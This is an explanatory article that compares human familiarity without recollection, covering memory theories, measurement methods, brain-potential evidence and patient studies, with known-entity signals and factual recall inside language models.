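# Familiarity without recollection in human memory and entity recognition in language models

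## Recognizing a name without knowing anything about its bearer

Familiarity without recollection is being sure one has encountered a face or a name before while recalling nothing else about it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show something outwardly similar. They have internal signals that mark a name as known, and those signals can be active when the model has no correct fact about the person to give. The similarity matters because these models sometimes fluently state false things about people, and a signal that indicates only that a name is known could be part of the reason.

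In the standard human example, a passenger on a bus sees a man and is certain of having seen him before, but cannot say who he is. The passenger wonders whether he is someone from work, a film star, a television commentator or the milkman, and eventually remembers that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, used this example to distinguish recognition by familiarity, which makes the passenger certain of having seen the man before, from identification by retrieval, which reveals that he is the butcher. On this account, the passenger searches memory by trying out contexts as cues. "Work" narrows the search but yields nothing, whereas "supermarket", together with the man's appearance, is specific enough to bring back the rest of the memory.

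Mandler called the scene an unusual case, infrequent in daily life and apparently absent from the laboratory, and held that familiarity and recollection normally operate together. He was not the first to describe it. In *The Butcher on the Bus*, MacLeod (2020) found a very similar story in Charles Osgood's 1953 textbook, where a well-dressed gentleman in a theater line turns out to be the man at the meat market, and traced the experience back through William James and James Mill to Aristotle. MacLeod wonders whether Mandler had read Osgood's version and forgotten the source.

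Familiarity is the sense or signal that one has met something before, without any detail about it. Recollection is the retrieval of specific details of an earlier encounter, such as where and when it took place. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* (Cowell, Barense and Sadil, 2019) describes how the two are thought to differ. Familiarity comes in degrees. Each encounter with an item makes it more familiar, so old items are on average more familiar than new ones, and a person can judge an item "old" from familiarity alone. Recollection fills in a pattern when a cue brings back details that were present at the original event but are absent now. Researchers who build formal models of memory still disagree about whether recognition draws on two processes or one.

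Recognition and recall are kinds of task. In a recognition task, a person judges or chooses an item that is in view, while a recall task requires the person to produce it. In *Clinical recognition memory testing in older adults should move beyond accuracy alone*, Kuruvilla (2026) warns against equating recognition with familiarity. A patient can get a passable recognition score mostly on familiarity, with little recollection, and the score alone will not show this.

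The last pair of terms comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1972 distinguished episodic memory, which is memory of events a person lived through, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge, such as which party a politician belongs to. Renoult and Rugg point out in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that, on Tulving's early account, semantic memory holds no record of how its content was learned. For example, most people know the capital of France but could not say when they learned it.

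The passenger on the bus cannot recall where they last met the man, which is an episodic detail, or that he is a butcher, which is a semantic fact one could know without remembering any visit to his shop. Only the semantic gap has an obvious counterpart in a language model, which can get facts about people right or wrong but has no past meetings with them to remember. The closest human measure is therefore the familiar-only response, in which someone judges a person familiar but can give no biographical fact about them.

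### Met before, or famous

"Familiar" also covers two states that experiments on names have to keep separate. One is knowing that a name has come up before, as someone may if they read the name Sebastian Weisdorf on a list yesterday. The other is knowing something about the name's bearer, as when someone hears the name Minnie Pearl and is sure that she is famous but has no idea what for.

People can judge recent and lifetime exposure separately. In *Late positive complex in event-related potentials tracks memory signals*, Yang, Laforge and colleagues (2019) showed 57 participants the names or concepts of everyday objects between one and nine times each. Participants' ratings of how often an item had just appeared correlated on average at 0.41 with the true count, and their ratings of lifetime exposure correlated at 0.51 with published norms. These correlations are moderate, but nearly every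 participant managed both judgments.

People can also mistake a familiar name for a famous one. In the first experiment on the false fame effect, Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read aloud invented or obscure names and then pick the famous names from a mixed list. People wrongly picked about 12% of the obscure names they had read when tested immediately, and 16% when tested a day later. The usual explanation is that the names still felt familiar after a day but the memory of the list had faded, so people reasonably attributed the familiarity to fame.

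Buchli (2026), in *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility*, tested that explanation by making the list harder to remember. After studying obscure names, students spent 90 seconds drawing the layout of their own home, drawing the layout of their parents' home, or reading a textbook aloud. Those who drew their parents' home made the most false fame judgments, and those who read aloud made the fewest. The experiment also included famous names like Minnie Pearl, which people in a pilot study had identified as famous only 60% to 70% of the time. These names were little known enough that participants could not readily say what the person had done.

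False fame is a smaller error than the ones language models make. Participants in these experiments found a name like Sebastian Weisdorf familiar and wrongly concluded that he was famous, but they didn't go on to invent details about him, such as a place of birth.

### Not stored, or not reached

A passenger who finds a man on the bus familiar may be unable to say who he is for either of two reasons. The passenger may once have known that he is the butcher, but nothing on the bus brings it to mind. Or the passenger may only have walked past him in the street and never learned his occupation.

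Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, introduced the terms psychologists still use for these cases. Information is available if it is in memory, and accessible if a person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. In their experiment, 929 high-school students in the Toronto area heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with category names introducing the words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then recalled the words without cues, while the other half saw the category names. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, the category names raised average recall by 19.8 words, or 126%, from roughly 16 words to 36. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so the extra 20 words must have been in the uncued students' memory too.

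Guessing from the category explains little of the benefit of cues. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list where the cues had helped least, leaving out one list with no reliable difference. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without. If those extra words had been free associations to the category, about 0.16 words would have been correct. The actual gain in correct words was more than ten times that.

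Koriat (2000) notes that someone who can't recall an acquaintance's name may recall it later, or may easily pick it out from a set of alternatives. Kuruvilla describes a clinical example in which two patients recall equally little, but one improves when shown the items and the other, who has forgotten them, hardly improves.

Experiments do not always separate the two cases, even when it would be easy to. In *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (2025), participants looked at famous faces and places and chose between "known", "tip of the tongue", "familiar" and "don't know". A tip-of-the-tongue state is the feeling that a known word is about to come. "Familiar" covered both participants who did not know the name and those who knew it but were far from recalling it. Only "known" and "tip of the tongue" answers were followed by a multiple-choice test of the name,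 so the study did not check how many of the names marked "familiar" were in memory.

Comparing people with language models requires distinguishing these two cases. Suppose a model gives a false birthplace for someone whose name it has processed thousands of times. If the model never learned the birthplace, it is like a person guessing about a well-known stranger, and no rewording of the question will help. If it did learn the birthplace but the question failed to elicit it, the model is closer to the passenger before "supermarket" comes to mind, and a better cue might work. A single wrong answer does not show which case applies. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) sorted names into known and unknown by whether a model could answer questions about them. They acknowledge that a model may guess facts about a person it does not know, or fail to recall the chosen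 facts about one it does.

### How a model answers "Where was X born?"

A language model is a network of numerical weights that training adjusts until the network predicts the next piece of text well. It does not work on whole names. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector passes up through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, every layer adds two updates to it:

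$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. The term $a^{\ell}$ comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text, and $m^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out what these updates do when a model completes a factual sentence. They disabled parts of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to see what stopped working. The process has roughly three steps.

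Early layers gather information at the last token of the name ("nea" in the example), the only one that can draw on all the name's other tokens. Geva and colleagues translated the vector at that position into its 50 best-matching vocabulary items and measured what share of them also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the person. By the later layers, the share was close to half. For the American football player Joe Montana, the items included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Switching off a run of early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

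Next, information about the type of attribute requested, such as a birthplace or an employer, reaches the final position, where the answer will begin. Attention heads in later layers then carry a matching attribute from the name to that position. In GPT-2, the top-ranked token of at least one attention update was the model's eventual answer in 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for the MLP updates. The heads select among many candidates, since just before this step the right attribute ranked on average about 1,000th among the tokens readable from the name's vector.

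The network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks one. That token may be only the start of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington". The system appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token. Abstention, meaning a reply such as "I don't know", uses the same procedure, so the system has to pick its first token over the first token of every city name.

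Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealized example. The network combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single Michael Jordan feature, and the weights attached to that feature add "plays basketball" whenever it is active. The association remains stored in the weights even when the feature is inactive. Beckmann adds that associations formed in training can be wrong. A model that gives a false birthplace may therefore have successfully retrieved a false association, which is a different fault from having nothing stored.

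Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in the newer Gemma 2 models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared models from several families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that GPT and LLaMA models fit the earlier account, but that in Qwen models early attention layers contribute more than MLPs. Their main DeepSeek example behaved like Qwen, as expected of a Qwen model retrained on DeepSeek's outputs. The broad order of events is a fair working picture, but the exact division of labor between attention layers and MLPs is not reliable.

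### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in a model's vector space. Beckmann compares such a direction, called a feature, to a slider set higher or lower for each token. A known-entity feature is one that is active on names the model can usually answer questions about.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions for each vector. Because so few are active on any one input, researchers can often give a direction a plain label by reading the texts that activate it.

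A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read one chosen property from a model's internal activity. The probes in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, take the contributions of individual attention heads as input, and their performance depends on how specific the relation is. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

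Steering addresses that second point. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the model's vector during processing,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

and sees whether the output changes. If pushing up a known-entity feature makes a model answer where it would otherwise have declined, the direction has some influence on that choice, at least at the strength $\alpha$ used.

Researchers commonly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to evaluate scores read from inside a model. For a score meant to predict correctness, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only ranking, even a high value does not establish which score should separate answering from abstaining.

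With these tools, researchers can look for the passenger's state, familiarity without recollection, in a language model. The passenger on the bus notices that they cannot place the man and keeps searching, so they are not confabulating. Psychologists use the word confabulation for a false statement made without intent to deceive and with no sign of doubt; in AI the usual word is hallucination. Is a model in the same state as the passenger when it invents a birthplace for a name it recognizes?

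## Theories of familiarity and recollection and how they are measured

A correct answer on a recognition test can rest on familiarity or recollection, so psychologists estimate the two contributions indirectly. Every estimate depends on an assumption about how they combine. For the same set of answers, the estimate of familiarity can be more than twice as high under one common assumption as under another.

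### Yonelinas's dual-process model

The psychologist Andrew Yonelinas's dual-process model is the best-known formal version of Mandler's idea. In this model, recollection either succeeds, with probability $R$, or fails completely, while familiarity varies in degree. A person answers "old" if they recollect the item or, failing that, if its familiarity exceeds a criterion they have set.

*Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, a study of birds that hide food, gives the equations. The familiarity of new items follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that of old items has the same spread but mean $d'$. With the criterion at $c$, the hit rate (the share of old items called old) and the false-alarm rate (the share of new items called old) are

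$$\text{hits} = R + (1-R)\,\Phi(d'-c), \qquad \text{false alarms} = \Phi(-c)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. $R$ is missing from the second equation because a new item has no earlier encounter to recollect.

If $R = 0.3$, $d' = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the person recollects 30% of the old items. Familiarity exceeds the criterion for about 69% of the rest ($\Phi(0.5)$), which adds 48 percentage points and brings the hit rate to about 78%. The false-alarm rate is about 31% ($\Phi(-0.5)$). Familiarity alone produces about six in ten of the hits.

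A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot determine three unknowns, as the study of titmice notes. Someone with no recollection and a $d'$ of 1.29 would also have a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31. Researchers therefore also collect confidence ratings. *Memory's double take*, which applies the method to short-term visual memory, treats each step on a six-point scale as a separate criterion and plots hits against false alarms at every step. The resulting curve is the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it is the AUROC. If both people accept only items they are nearly certain about, with $c = 2$, each accepts 2% of new items, but the person in the example recognizes 41% of old items and the person with no recollection recognizes 24%.

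This basic model does not include false recollection. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* adds it for test items that resemble studied ones. A person may retrieve details that wrongly link the new item to the old one, or may recollect the old item well enough to reject the new one. A language model's invention of a birthplace is closer to false recollection than to false fame, because in false recollection the person supplies a detail as well as a wrong judgment.

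### Remember and know

Tulving proposed measuring recollection and familiarity by asking people directly. After calling an item old, participants answer "remember" if they can recall some detail of encountering it, and "know" if they are sure they encountered it but recall no detail. *Repetition priming affects guessing not familiarity* (Tunney and Fernie, 2007) describes the standard instructions, which use faces to explain the difference. Participants should answer "remember" if a face brings back the person's name and the topic of a conversation, and "know" if it brings back neither. These instructions treat the name as a sign of recollection, like the conversation topic, although a name is a semantic fact and the topic is an episodic detail.

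Tulving originally connected "know" with semantic memory. *Old-new ERP effects and remote memories* points out that the word suits existing knowledge better than a sense of having seen something recently. Its participants chose between "recollect" and "familiar" instead. When the items are names, "know" could mean either that the name is famous or that the participant saw it recently.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection?* (Taylor and Henson, 2012) lists several, including whether the instructions distinguish remembering from confidence and whether participants may answer "guess". In one study it cites, people used the two categories more accurately when the experimenters called them "type A memory" and "type B memory".

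The "guess" option undermined one influential piece of evidence for two processes. Suparna Rajaram flashed a word very briefly before each test word. When the two words were the same, people gave more "know" responses but no more "remember" responses, which suggested that the flash increased familiarity but not recollection. Tunney and Fernie ran a similar experiment with 20 people and let them answer "guess". Flashing the same word reliably increased only "guess" responses, and only for new words. Some of the earlier "know" responses may therefore have been guesses, though 20 people are too few to rule out a small effect on "know" responses.

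Taylor and Henson found that briefly flashing a word before the test word can also increase "remember" responses. This happened when the two words were related in meaning, such as "cow" before "horse", but only if other trials flashed the test word itself. People may mistake the ease with which associations come to mind for recollection. A "remember" response therefore doesn't guarantee that someone has retrieved a detail.

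### Process dissociation

Jacoby's method compares a task in which familiarity and recollection favor the same answer with one in which they favor opposite answers, rather than asking people to describe their experience. The idea grew out of his work on false fame. In one experiment, participants read 40 non-famous names aloud, either with full attention or while listening for target digits, and the experimenters then told them that none of those people was famous. Recollecting that a name had been on the list was therefore a reason to answer "not famous", while its familiarity still suggested fame. Balota (2026) reports in *Attention, memory and consciousness* that distracted readers called the listed names famous more often than new non-famous names, while attentive readers did so less often.

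In 1991 Jacoby turned this opposition into a way of measuring the two processes. Participants read some words or solved them as anagrams, and then heard a second set. In the inclusion test they answered "old" to any word from either set. In the exclusion test they answered "old" only to words they had heard. For a word from the first set, the probabilities of an "old" response are

$$\text{inclusion} = R + (1-R)F, \qquad \text{exclusion} = (1-R)F$$

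Here $F$ is the probability that familiarity alone is enough for an "old" response. In the inclusion test, either familiarity or recollection is enough for that response. In the exclusion test, people reject a word if they recollect reading it, so they wrongly accept it only if it is familiar and they don't recollect reading it.

Suppose people accept 80% of these words under inclusion and 35% under exclusion. The estimate of recollection is $R = 0.80 - 0.35 = 0.45$. Dividing 0.35 by 0.55, the proportion of words that people did not recollect, gives a familiarity estimate of $F \approx 0.64$.

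Jacoby found that dividing attention lowered the estimate of recollection ($R$) but had little effect on the estimate of familiarity ($F$). Balota reports an average effect of 0.24 on $R$ and 0.002 on $F$ across 20 studies of factors such as attention, response speed and age. This difference suggests that the two estimates measure different things.

The equations, however, assume independence, meaning that an item is equally likely to be familiar whether or not the person recollects it. Two alternatives are redundancy, under which every recollected item is also familiar, and exclusivity, under which no item is both recollected and familiar. The estimate of recollection is 0.45 under all three assumptions, but the estimate of familiarity is 0.64 under independence, 0.80 under redundancy and 0.35 under exclusivity.

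A test with 45% "remember" and 35% "know" responses would give the same three estimates. Researchers who assume independence divide the "know" rate by the share of items without a "remember" response, as *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* does. Balota describes the assumption behind the uncorrected reports as exclusivity, while *Recognition memory for pictorial material in subclinical depression* describes it as redundancy.

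Assuming the wrong relationship between recollection and familiarity can produce a spurious effect. Suppose redundancy is true, 80% of items are familiar, and longer study raises recollection from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing familiarity. The exclusion error rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and familiarity estimated with the independence equations drops from 0.75 to 0.60.

Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman found that longer study seemed to reduce familiarity, and that the estimates of familiarity and recollection were correlated. Jacoby replied that their instructions had encouraged people to produce the first word that came to mind and then check whether they recognized it. He reproduced their result with those instructions, and got results consistent with independence when he discouraged the checking. He and a colleague also argued that averaging over people or items can create correlations even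 when the processes are independent on each trial. Independence is therefore still plausible but not established, so absolute values of $F$ are less reliable than differences between conditions, and even those differences can be misleading when recollection also changes.

### One process or two

John Dunn, Larry Squire and others hold that recognition uses only one kind of evidence, the strength of a memory. On this view, people answer "remember" when that strength passes a high criterion and "know" when it passes only a lower one. Placing the two criteria about one standard deviation apart produces the figures of 45% "remember" and 35% "know" exactly, without a separate recollection process.

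Confidence ratings do not easily settle the matter either. In a single-process model, old items can vary more in strength than new ones, since people learn some items better than others. If old items have a mean strength of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.48, the model gives the same hit rates as the earlier dual-process example at both criteria, 0.78 and 0.41. At an intermediate criterion, $c = 1$, the single-process model predicts 0.67 and the dual-process model predicts 0.65. An experiment would need a lot of data to detect that difference. Evidence from patients with amnesia is also mixed.

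*Modeling behavior in different delay match to sample tasks* shows that a single network can produce both kinds of memory, which differ only in how strongly the same connections store them. Presenting an image once leaves a weak trace in the network's connections, which can signal that the image is old but cannot sustain the corresponding pattern of activity. After several presentations, the trace is strong enough to sustain that activity.

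John Wixted and Laura Mickes take a position between these views. They keep familiarity and recollection as separate sources of evidence but treat both as continuous, so a person can recollect a little or a lot. The person then bases the decision on the sum of the two strengths. Oberauer (2018), in *On the Automaticity of Familiarity in Short-term Recognition*, remarks that such a model could also be read as a single retrieval process that uses two kinds of information, the strength of the item itself and its links to a context. On this reading, familiarity without recollection is still possible when the item is strong but its links are weak or missing.

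Speed seems to offer another way to separate familiarity from recollection. People who have very little time to answer rely mainly on familiarity, according to *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007). Many theorists have also considered familiarity automatic, meaning that it doesn't draw on limited mental capacity. Oberauer tested this by having people classify a tone and then judge whether an item matched the one they had just seen at a particular place on the screen. An item from a different place is familiar but wrong, and rejecting it takes extra time. If familiarity could build up while a person was still busy with the tone, this extra time should have grown as the two tasks overlapped more, but in four experiments it did not. At least for short lists held briefly in mind, familiarity seems to need the same limited capacity as recollection.

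Cowell and colleagues question the concept of recollection and leave open how many processes there are. They argue that the concept combines an operation (completing a stored pattern from a partial cue) with a kind of content (the unique association of an event with its context). If the two are separated, remembering that the passenger on the bus is a butcher could use the same operation as remembering a visit to his shop. A language model could use a similar operation to supply a person's birthplace.

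### Evidence from brain potentials

Because both kinds of theory can fit the same answers, researchers have also looked for separate brain signals for familiarity and recollection. They record voltages at the scalp and average them over many trials, aligned to when each item appears. Items that people correctly recognize produce more positive voltages than new items they correctly reject. One such difference appears over the front of the head at about 300 to 500 milliseconds, and another further back, over the parietal area, at about 500 to 800 milliseconds. Dual-process theorists attribute the early frontal effect to familiarity and the later parietal effect to recollection.

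Kwon, Rugg and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, combined 47 experiments with 1,000 young adults. To isolate recollection, these experiments compared, for example, old items that people said they remembered with old items they said they only knew. To isolate familiarity, they compared old items that people only knew with new items they rejected. Other experiments made similar comparisons using memory for the context of an item, such as the voice that had spoken it, or for which items had appeared together. The average effects, in standard-deviation units (Hedges' $g$), were:

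| Brain potential | Familiarity comparison | Recollection comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Early frontal | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Later parietal | 0.72 | 1.30 |

On average, the frontal and parietal potentials showed their larger effects in different comparisons, as dual-process theory predicts. If recollection were only stronger memory, both should show the larger effect in the same comparison. The difference between comparisons was not statistically significant for either potential alone ($p = 0.157$ for the frontal and $p = 0.082$ for the parietal). But in the 25 experiments that measured all four effects, the crossover between the two potentials was significant ($p = 0.005$).

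The sizable parietal effect for familiarity is hard to reconcile with a theory in which recollection either happens or does not. Kwon and colleagues suggest that some items classed as only familiar also brought back details, for instance when a participant forgot which voice had spoken a word but remembered what they had thought on hearing it. They also reanalyzed raw data from six experiments by one laboratory. Each potential was larger for its expected process in the expected time window, but the parietal timing result came mainly from two of the six experiments, and the effects did not differ in location on the scalp.

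Small samples add to the uncertainty. Kwon and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need at least 66 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the frontal difference, but the experiments they combined had between 9 and 60. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, although the differences between familiarity and recollection showed no such sign. Kwon and colleagues describe their results as qualified support for two processes. They also find that redundancy fits better than independence, which counts against the usual estimates of $F$ because those assume independence.

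### Why familiarity may be cheap to store

Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001), in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, give a reason a brain might have a separate system for familiarity. In their network models, far more patterns can be judged familiar than recalled.

The simplest case is a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory in which each of $N$ neurons connects to all the others and is either active (+1) or inactive (−1). Storing a pattern strengthens the connections between neurons in the same state and weakens those between neurons in opposite states. To recall a pattern, the network starts from part of it, and the neurons adjust one another until they settle into the whole. A familiarity judgment needs only one number, the network's energy, which depends on all the connections at once:

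$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\left(\xi^{\mu}\cdot x\right)^2$$

Here $x$ is the pattern being judged, $\xi^{1}$ to $\xi^{P}$ are the stored patterns, and $\xi^{\mu}\cdot x$ is the number of neurons on which the two patterns agree minus the number on which they disagree.

Suppose a network of $N = 1{,}000$ neurons has stored $P = 23{,}000$ random patterns. If $x$ is one of them, its own term lowers the energy by $N/2 = 500$. The other patterns resemble $x$ only by chance and add random variation with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{P/2} \approx 107$. A cutoff halfway between the typical energies of old and new patterns is 250 from each, or about 2.3 standard deviations, so the network makes errors on about 1% of patterns. This matches the capacity that Bogacz and colleagues give for 99% reliability, $0.023N^2$.

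The same network can recall only $0.145N$ patterns, or 145. (*Attractor Metabolic Networks* cites a slightly lower theoretical value, $0.138N$.) In recall, each neuron has to reach its correct state using only its own roughly $N$ connections. The interference it receives depends on $P/N$, so the number of stored patterns, $P$, can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. A familiarity judgment is a single judgment based on the energy, which uses all of the roughly $N^2$ connections. Doubling the network to 2,000 neurons would double the number of patterns it can recall, to 290, and quadruple the number it can recognize as familiar, to 92,000.

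Between these limits, the network has familiarity without recollection. With 5,000 stored patterns, the 1,000-neuron network could tell old patterns from new ones almost without error, but it would have stored far too many to recall them.

In *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, Bogacz and Brown (2003) attribute the difference between 145 recalled patterns and 23,000 familiarity judgments to the size of each output. Recalling a person's name and the occasion of a meeting means restoring the states of many neurons, while a familiarity judgment is a single yes or no. Recall still produces more output in total, because the 145 patterns contain 145,000 binary values.

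No neuron could calculate the energy directly, so Bogacz and colleagues also built a more realistic network, modeled on neurons in the perirhinal cortex, a region of the temporal lobe, that respond strongly to new images and only weakly or briefly to familiar ones. With $N$ neurons, the network can judge the familiarity of $0.012N^2$ patterns with 1% error, or about $0.003N^2$ with one error in a million. For 1,000 neurons, that is 12,000 and 3,000 patterns. Scaled up to rough counts of human neurons and connections, it could judge about 100 million. Bogacz and colleagues estimated that part of the hippocampus, another temporal-lobe structure, could recall about 100,000. Human performance at least makes a large capacity for familiarity plausible. After Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures once each, they could pick the old picture over a new one with 83% accuracy.

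These figures assume noise-free neurons and random, unrelated patterns with about half the neurons active in each. Real images share features, so their patterns are correlated. In Bogacz and Brown's simulations with 200 neurons and a correlation of 0.04 between inputs, a network that learned by strengthening the connections from active inputs lost more than four-fifths of its capacity. A network that learned by weakening those connections kept almost 90%, because it ignored the features that many patterns shared. Brown and Banks (2015), in *In search of a recognition memory engram*, conclude from animal evidence that weakening connections is critical to familiarity in the perirhinal cortex, which favors the second kind of network.

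These networks can also classify a new pattern as familiar because it resembles patterns they were trained on. Bogacz and colleagues trained their model on 15 patterns that each overlapped with the same new pattern, which was left out of training. The model classified the new pattern as familiar in 62.4% of 1,000 runs. Similarly, people who hear "sugar", "sour" and "chocolate" often claim to have heard "sweet".

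One Hopfield network can both recall patterns and judge their familiarity from the same connections, so the capacity argument does not require two separate stores. The argument's constants do not apply to language models, which have a different architecture and learn by different rules. The difference in output size still applies, because indicating that a name is known takes a single yes or no, while giving the person's birthplace means selecting one place from thousands.

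## Diary records and patients with familiarity but no facts

Most experiments on familiarity and recollection test memory for items people encountered a short time before. The passenger on the bus has a longer history with the butcher, but can recall neither any facts about him nor ever meeting him. Studies of everyday errors, celebrities' faces and voices, and people with brain damage suggest that these two losses can occur separately.

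### Errors in everyday life

In 1985 the psychologists Andrew Young, Dennis Hay and Andrew Ellis published a diary study of how people fail to recognize one another. According to Psychology Explains the World's *A Diary Study of Face Recognition*, 11 men and 11 women answered an advertisement at Lancaster University. For eight weeks they wrote down each error or difficulty as soon as possible after it happened. Burton, Jenkins and Robertson (2019), in *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face*, put the number of recorded incidents at more than 900.

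In some entries, the diarist found a person familiar but recalled nothing else about them, as in Mandler's example. In others, the diarist knew a good deal about a person but couldn't recall the name. Nobody reported recalling a person's name but no other fact about them. If such errors made up 1 in 300, 900 entries would contain three on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. This assumes the entries are independent, which is doubtful because only 22 people wrote them. Diarists may also have left out such cases because they recalled the right name and didn't think of the episode as an error.

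Diaries can't show how common familiar-only responses are, because people don't write down every time they recognize someone without trouble. Hay, Young and Ellis studied the question in the laboratory in *Routes through the Face Recognition System* (1991). They showed people famous and unfamiliar faces and asked whether each face was familiar, what they knew about the person, and the person's name. Participants could give appropriate facts for 94% of the faces they found familiar, so about 6% produced a familiar-only response. Again, nobody in the first of the two experiments named a face without knowing anything else about the person.

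### From a familiar face to a name

Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young's 1986 stage model explains why people don't recall a name without also recalling facts about the person. Each known face has its own recognition unit, which responds to that face from any angle. Known voices and written names have their own units too. When a unit becomes active, the face, voice or name feels familiar. Activity then passes to a person identity node, which contains facts such as an occupation. The name is retrieved last, and only through those facts. A familiar-only response occurs when the recognition unit is active but the node is not.

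Response times fit this order. Hanley and Cowell (1988) note in *The effects of different types of retrieval cues* that people are faster to judge that a famous face is familiar than to classify the person's occupation, and slowest to produce the name. When all the famous faces belong to politicians, occupation judgments get faster but familiarity judgments do not.

Written names are different, since people read them aloud faster than they judge them familiar. A question put to a language model, such as "Where was X born?", already contains the name, so the corresponding human step is from a familiar name to a fact, rather than the notoriously difficult step from a face to a name.

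Burton and colleagues argue that everyday experience makes people seem worse at names than they are, because in a social encounter they only have to recognize a face but have to recall the name. When 24 participants studied 40 strangers' faces and names and then took recognition tests, they were right about 83% to 85% of the time for names and 64% to 73% for faces. But the difference between recognition and recall doesn't explain why people recall names after occupations, since they have to recall both. People also find names harder to learn than occupations even when the word is the same, as when a man is called Baker rather than being a baker.

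In 1990 Burton, Bruce and Johnston built a computer network based on the stage model, with two changes. First, the person nodes, rather than the recognition units, signal familiarity. Recognition units pass activity to these nodes, and a face, voice or name feels familiar when its node's activity crosses a threshold. Second, facts are stored outside the person nodes, in a separate pool of units that the network can reach only through those nodes.

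Activity in this network flows onward before any stage has finished, so a node can be partly active. Suppose, for illustration, that a node signals familiarity at an activity of 0.3 but brings back an occupation only at 0.6. A face that raises the node's activity to 0.8 would bring back the occupation. A voice with weaker connections might raise it only to 0.4, so the person would seem familiar but their occupation would not come to mind.

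The person node loosely resembles Beckmann's Michael Jordan feature, which is active for the name and has weights that add "plays basketball". But Geva and colleagues could read many attributes from the vector at the end of a name before the model selected one, so the vector holds much more than an empty node would.

### Patient ME

The two models make different predictions about someone who can reach the person node but not the facts. Edward de Haan, Young and Freda Newcombe described such a patient, ME, in 1991. She was about as good as healthy people at judging whether faces, voices and names were familiar, but was severely impaired when asked for biographical facts about the people they belonged to. She could still match famous faces to the right names.

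The matching result is difficult for the stage model to explain, as Hanley, Smith and Hadfield (1998) argue in *I Recognise You but I Can't Place You*. Face units and name units are separate, so neither kind is enough to match a face to a name. ME must have reached the point where the two routes meet, which in both models is the person node. In the stage model that node contains the facts about the person, so a patient who reaches it should be able to recall them. In the network model the facts are stored in a separate pool, and a break between the node and that pool would leave familiarity and matching intact but prevent her from retrieving anything else she knew about the person.

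The network model explains ME's results without an extra assumption, although other patients who make many familiar-only responses cannot always match faces to names. The stage model could also explain them if ME's nodes still held a little information, enough for matching but not for recall. Bruce and Young had not specified how a node could both store facts and give access to them, so their model could be amended in this way.

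ME's scores don't establish whether the stored facts had been destroyed or were intact but inaccessible because of a broken connection. Either fault would leave her able to tell that a name was familiar but unable to say why.

### Familiar voices and familiar faces

Healthy people also make familiar-only responses, and Hanley and colleagues asked whether these have the same cause as ME's. They used extracts of 10 to 15 seconds from television interviews with 40 celebrities and 20 people who weren't famous. The extracts gave no clue to the speaker's identity. Thirty students watched them without sound, and another thirty only heard them.

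On average, students found 37.4 of the 40 famous faces familiar and recalled the occupation for 92% of those. They found 28.1 of the voices familiar and recalled the occupation for 63% of those. Familiarity without recall of any facts about the person was more common for voices at every level of rated familiarity, including the highest, so a strong sense of knowing someone doesn't guarantee access to facts about them.

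Some of the familiar-only voices could have been guesses, since students also called 32% of the unknown voices familiar, compared with 21% of the unknown faces. To check this, Hanley and colleagues compared the 16 students who were best at telling famous from unknown voices with the 12 who were worst at telling famous from unknown faces. The two groups called celebrities familiar almost equally often (439 times for voices and 435 for faces) and made similar numbers of false alarms (68 and 72). The voice group still made 142 familiar-only responses, about three times the face group's 48. In a second experiment, the researchers gave all students a transcript of what each person said, in case the words had made the voices seem familiar. Students still recalled occupations for more of the familiar faces (85%) than the familiar voices (52%).

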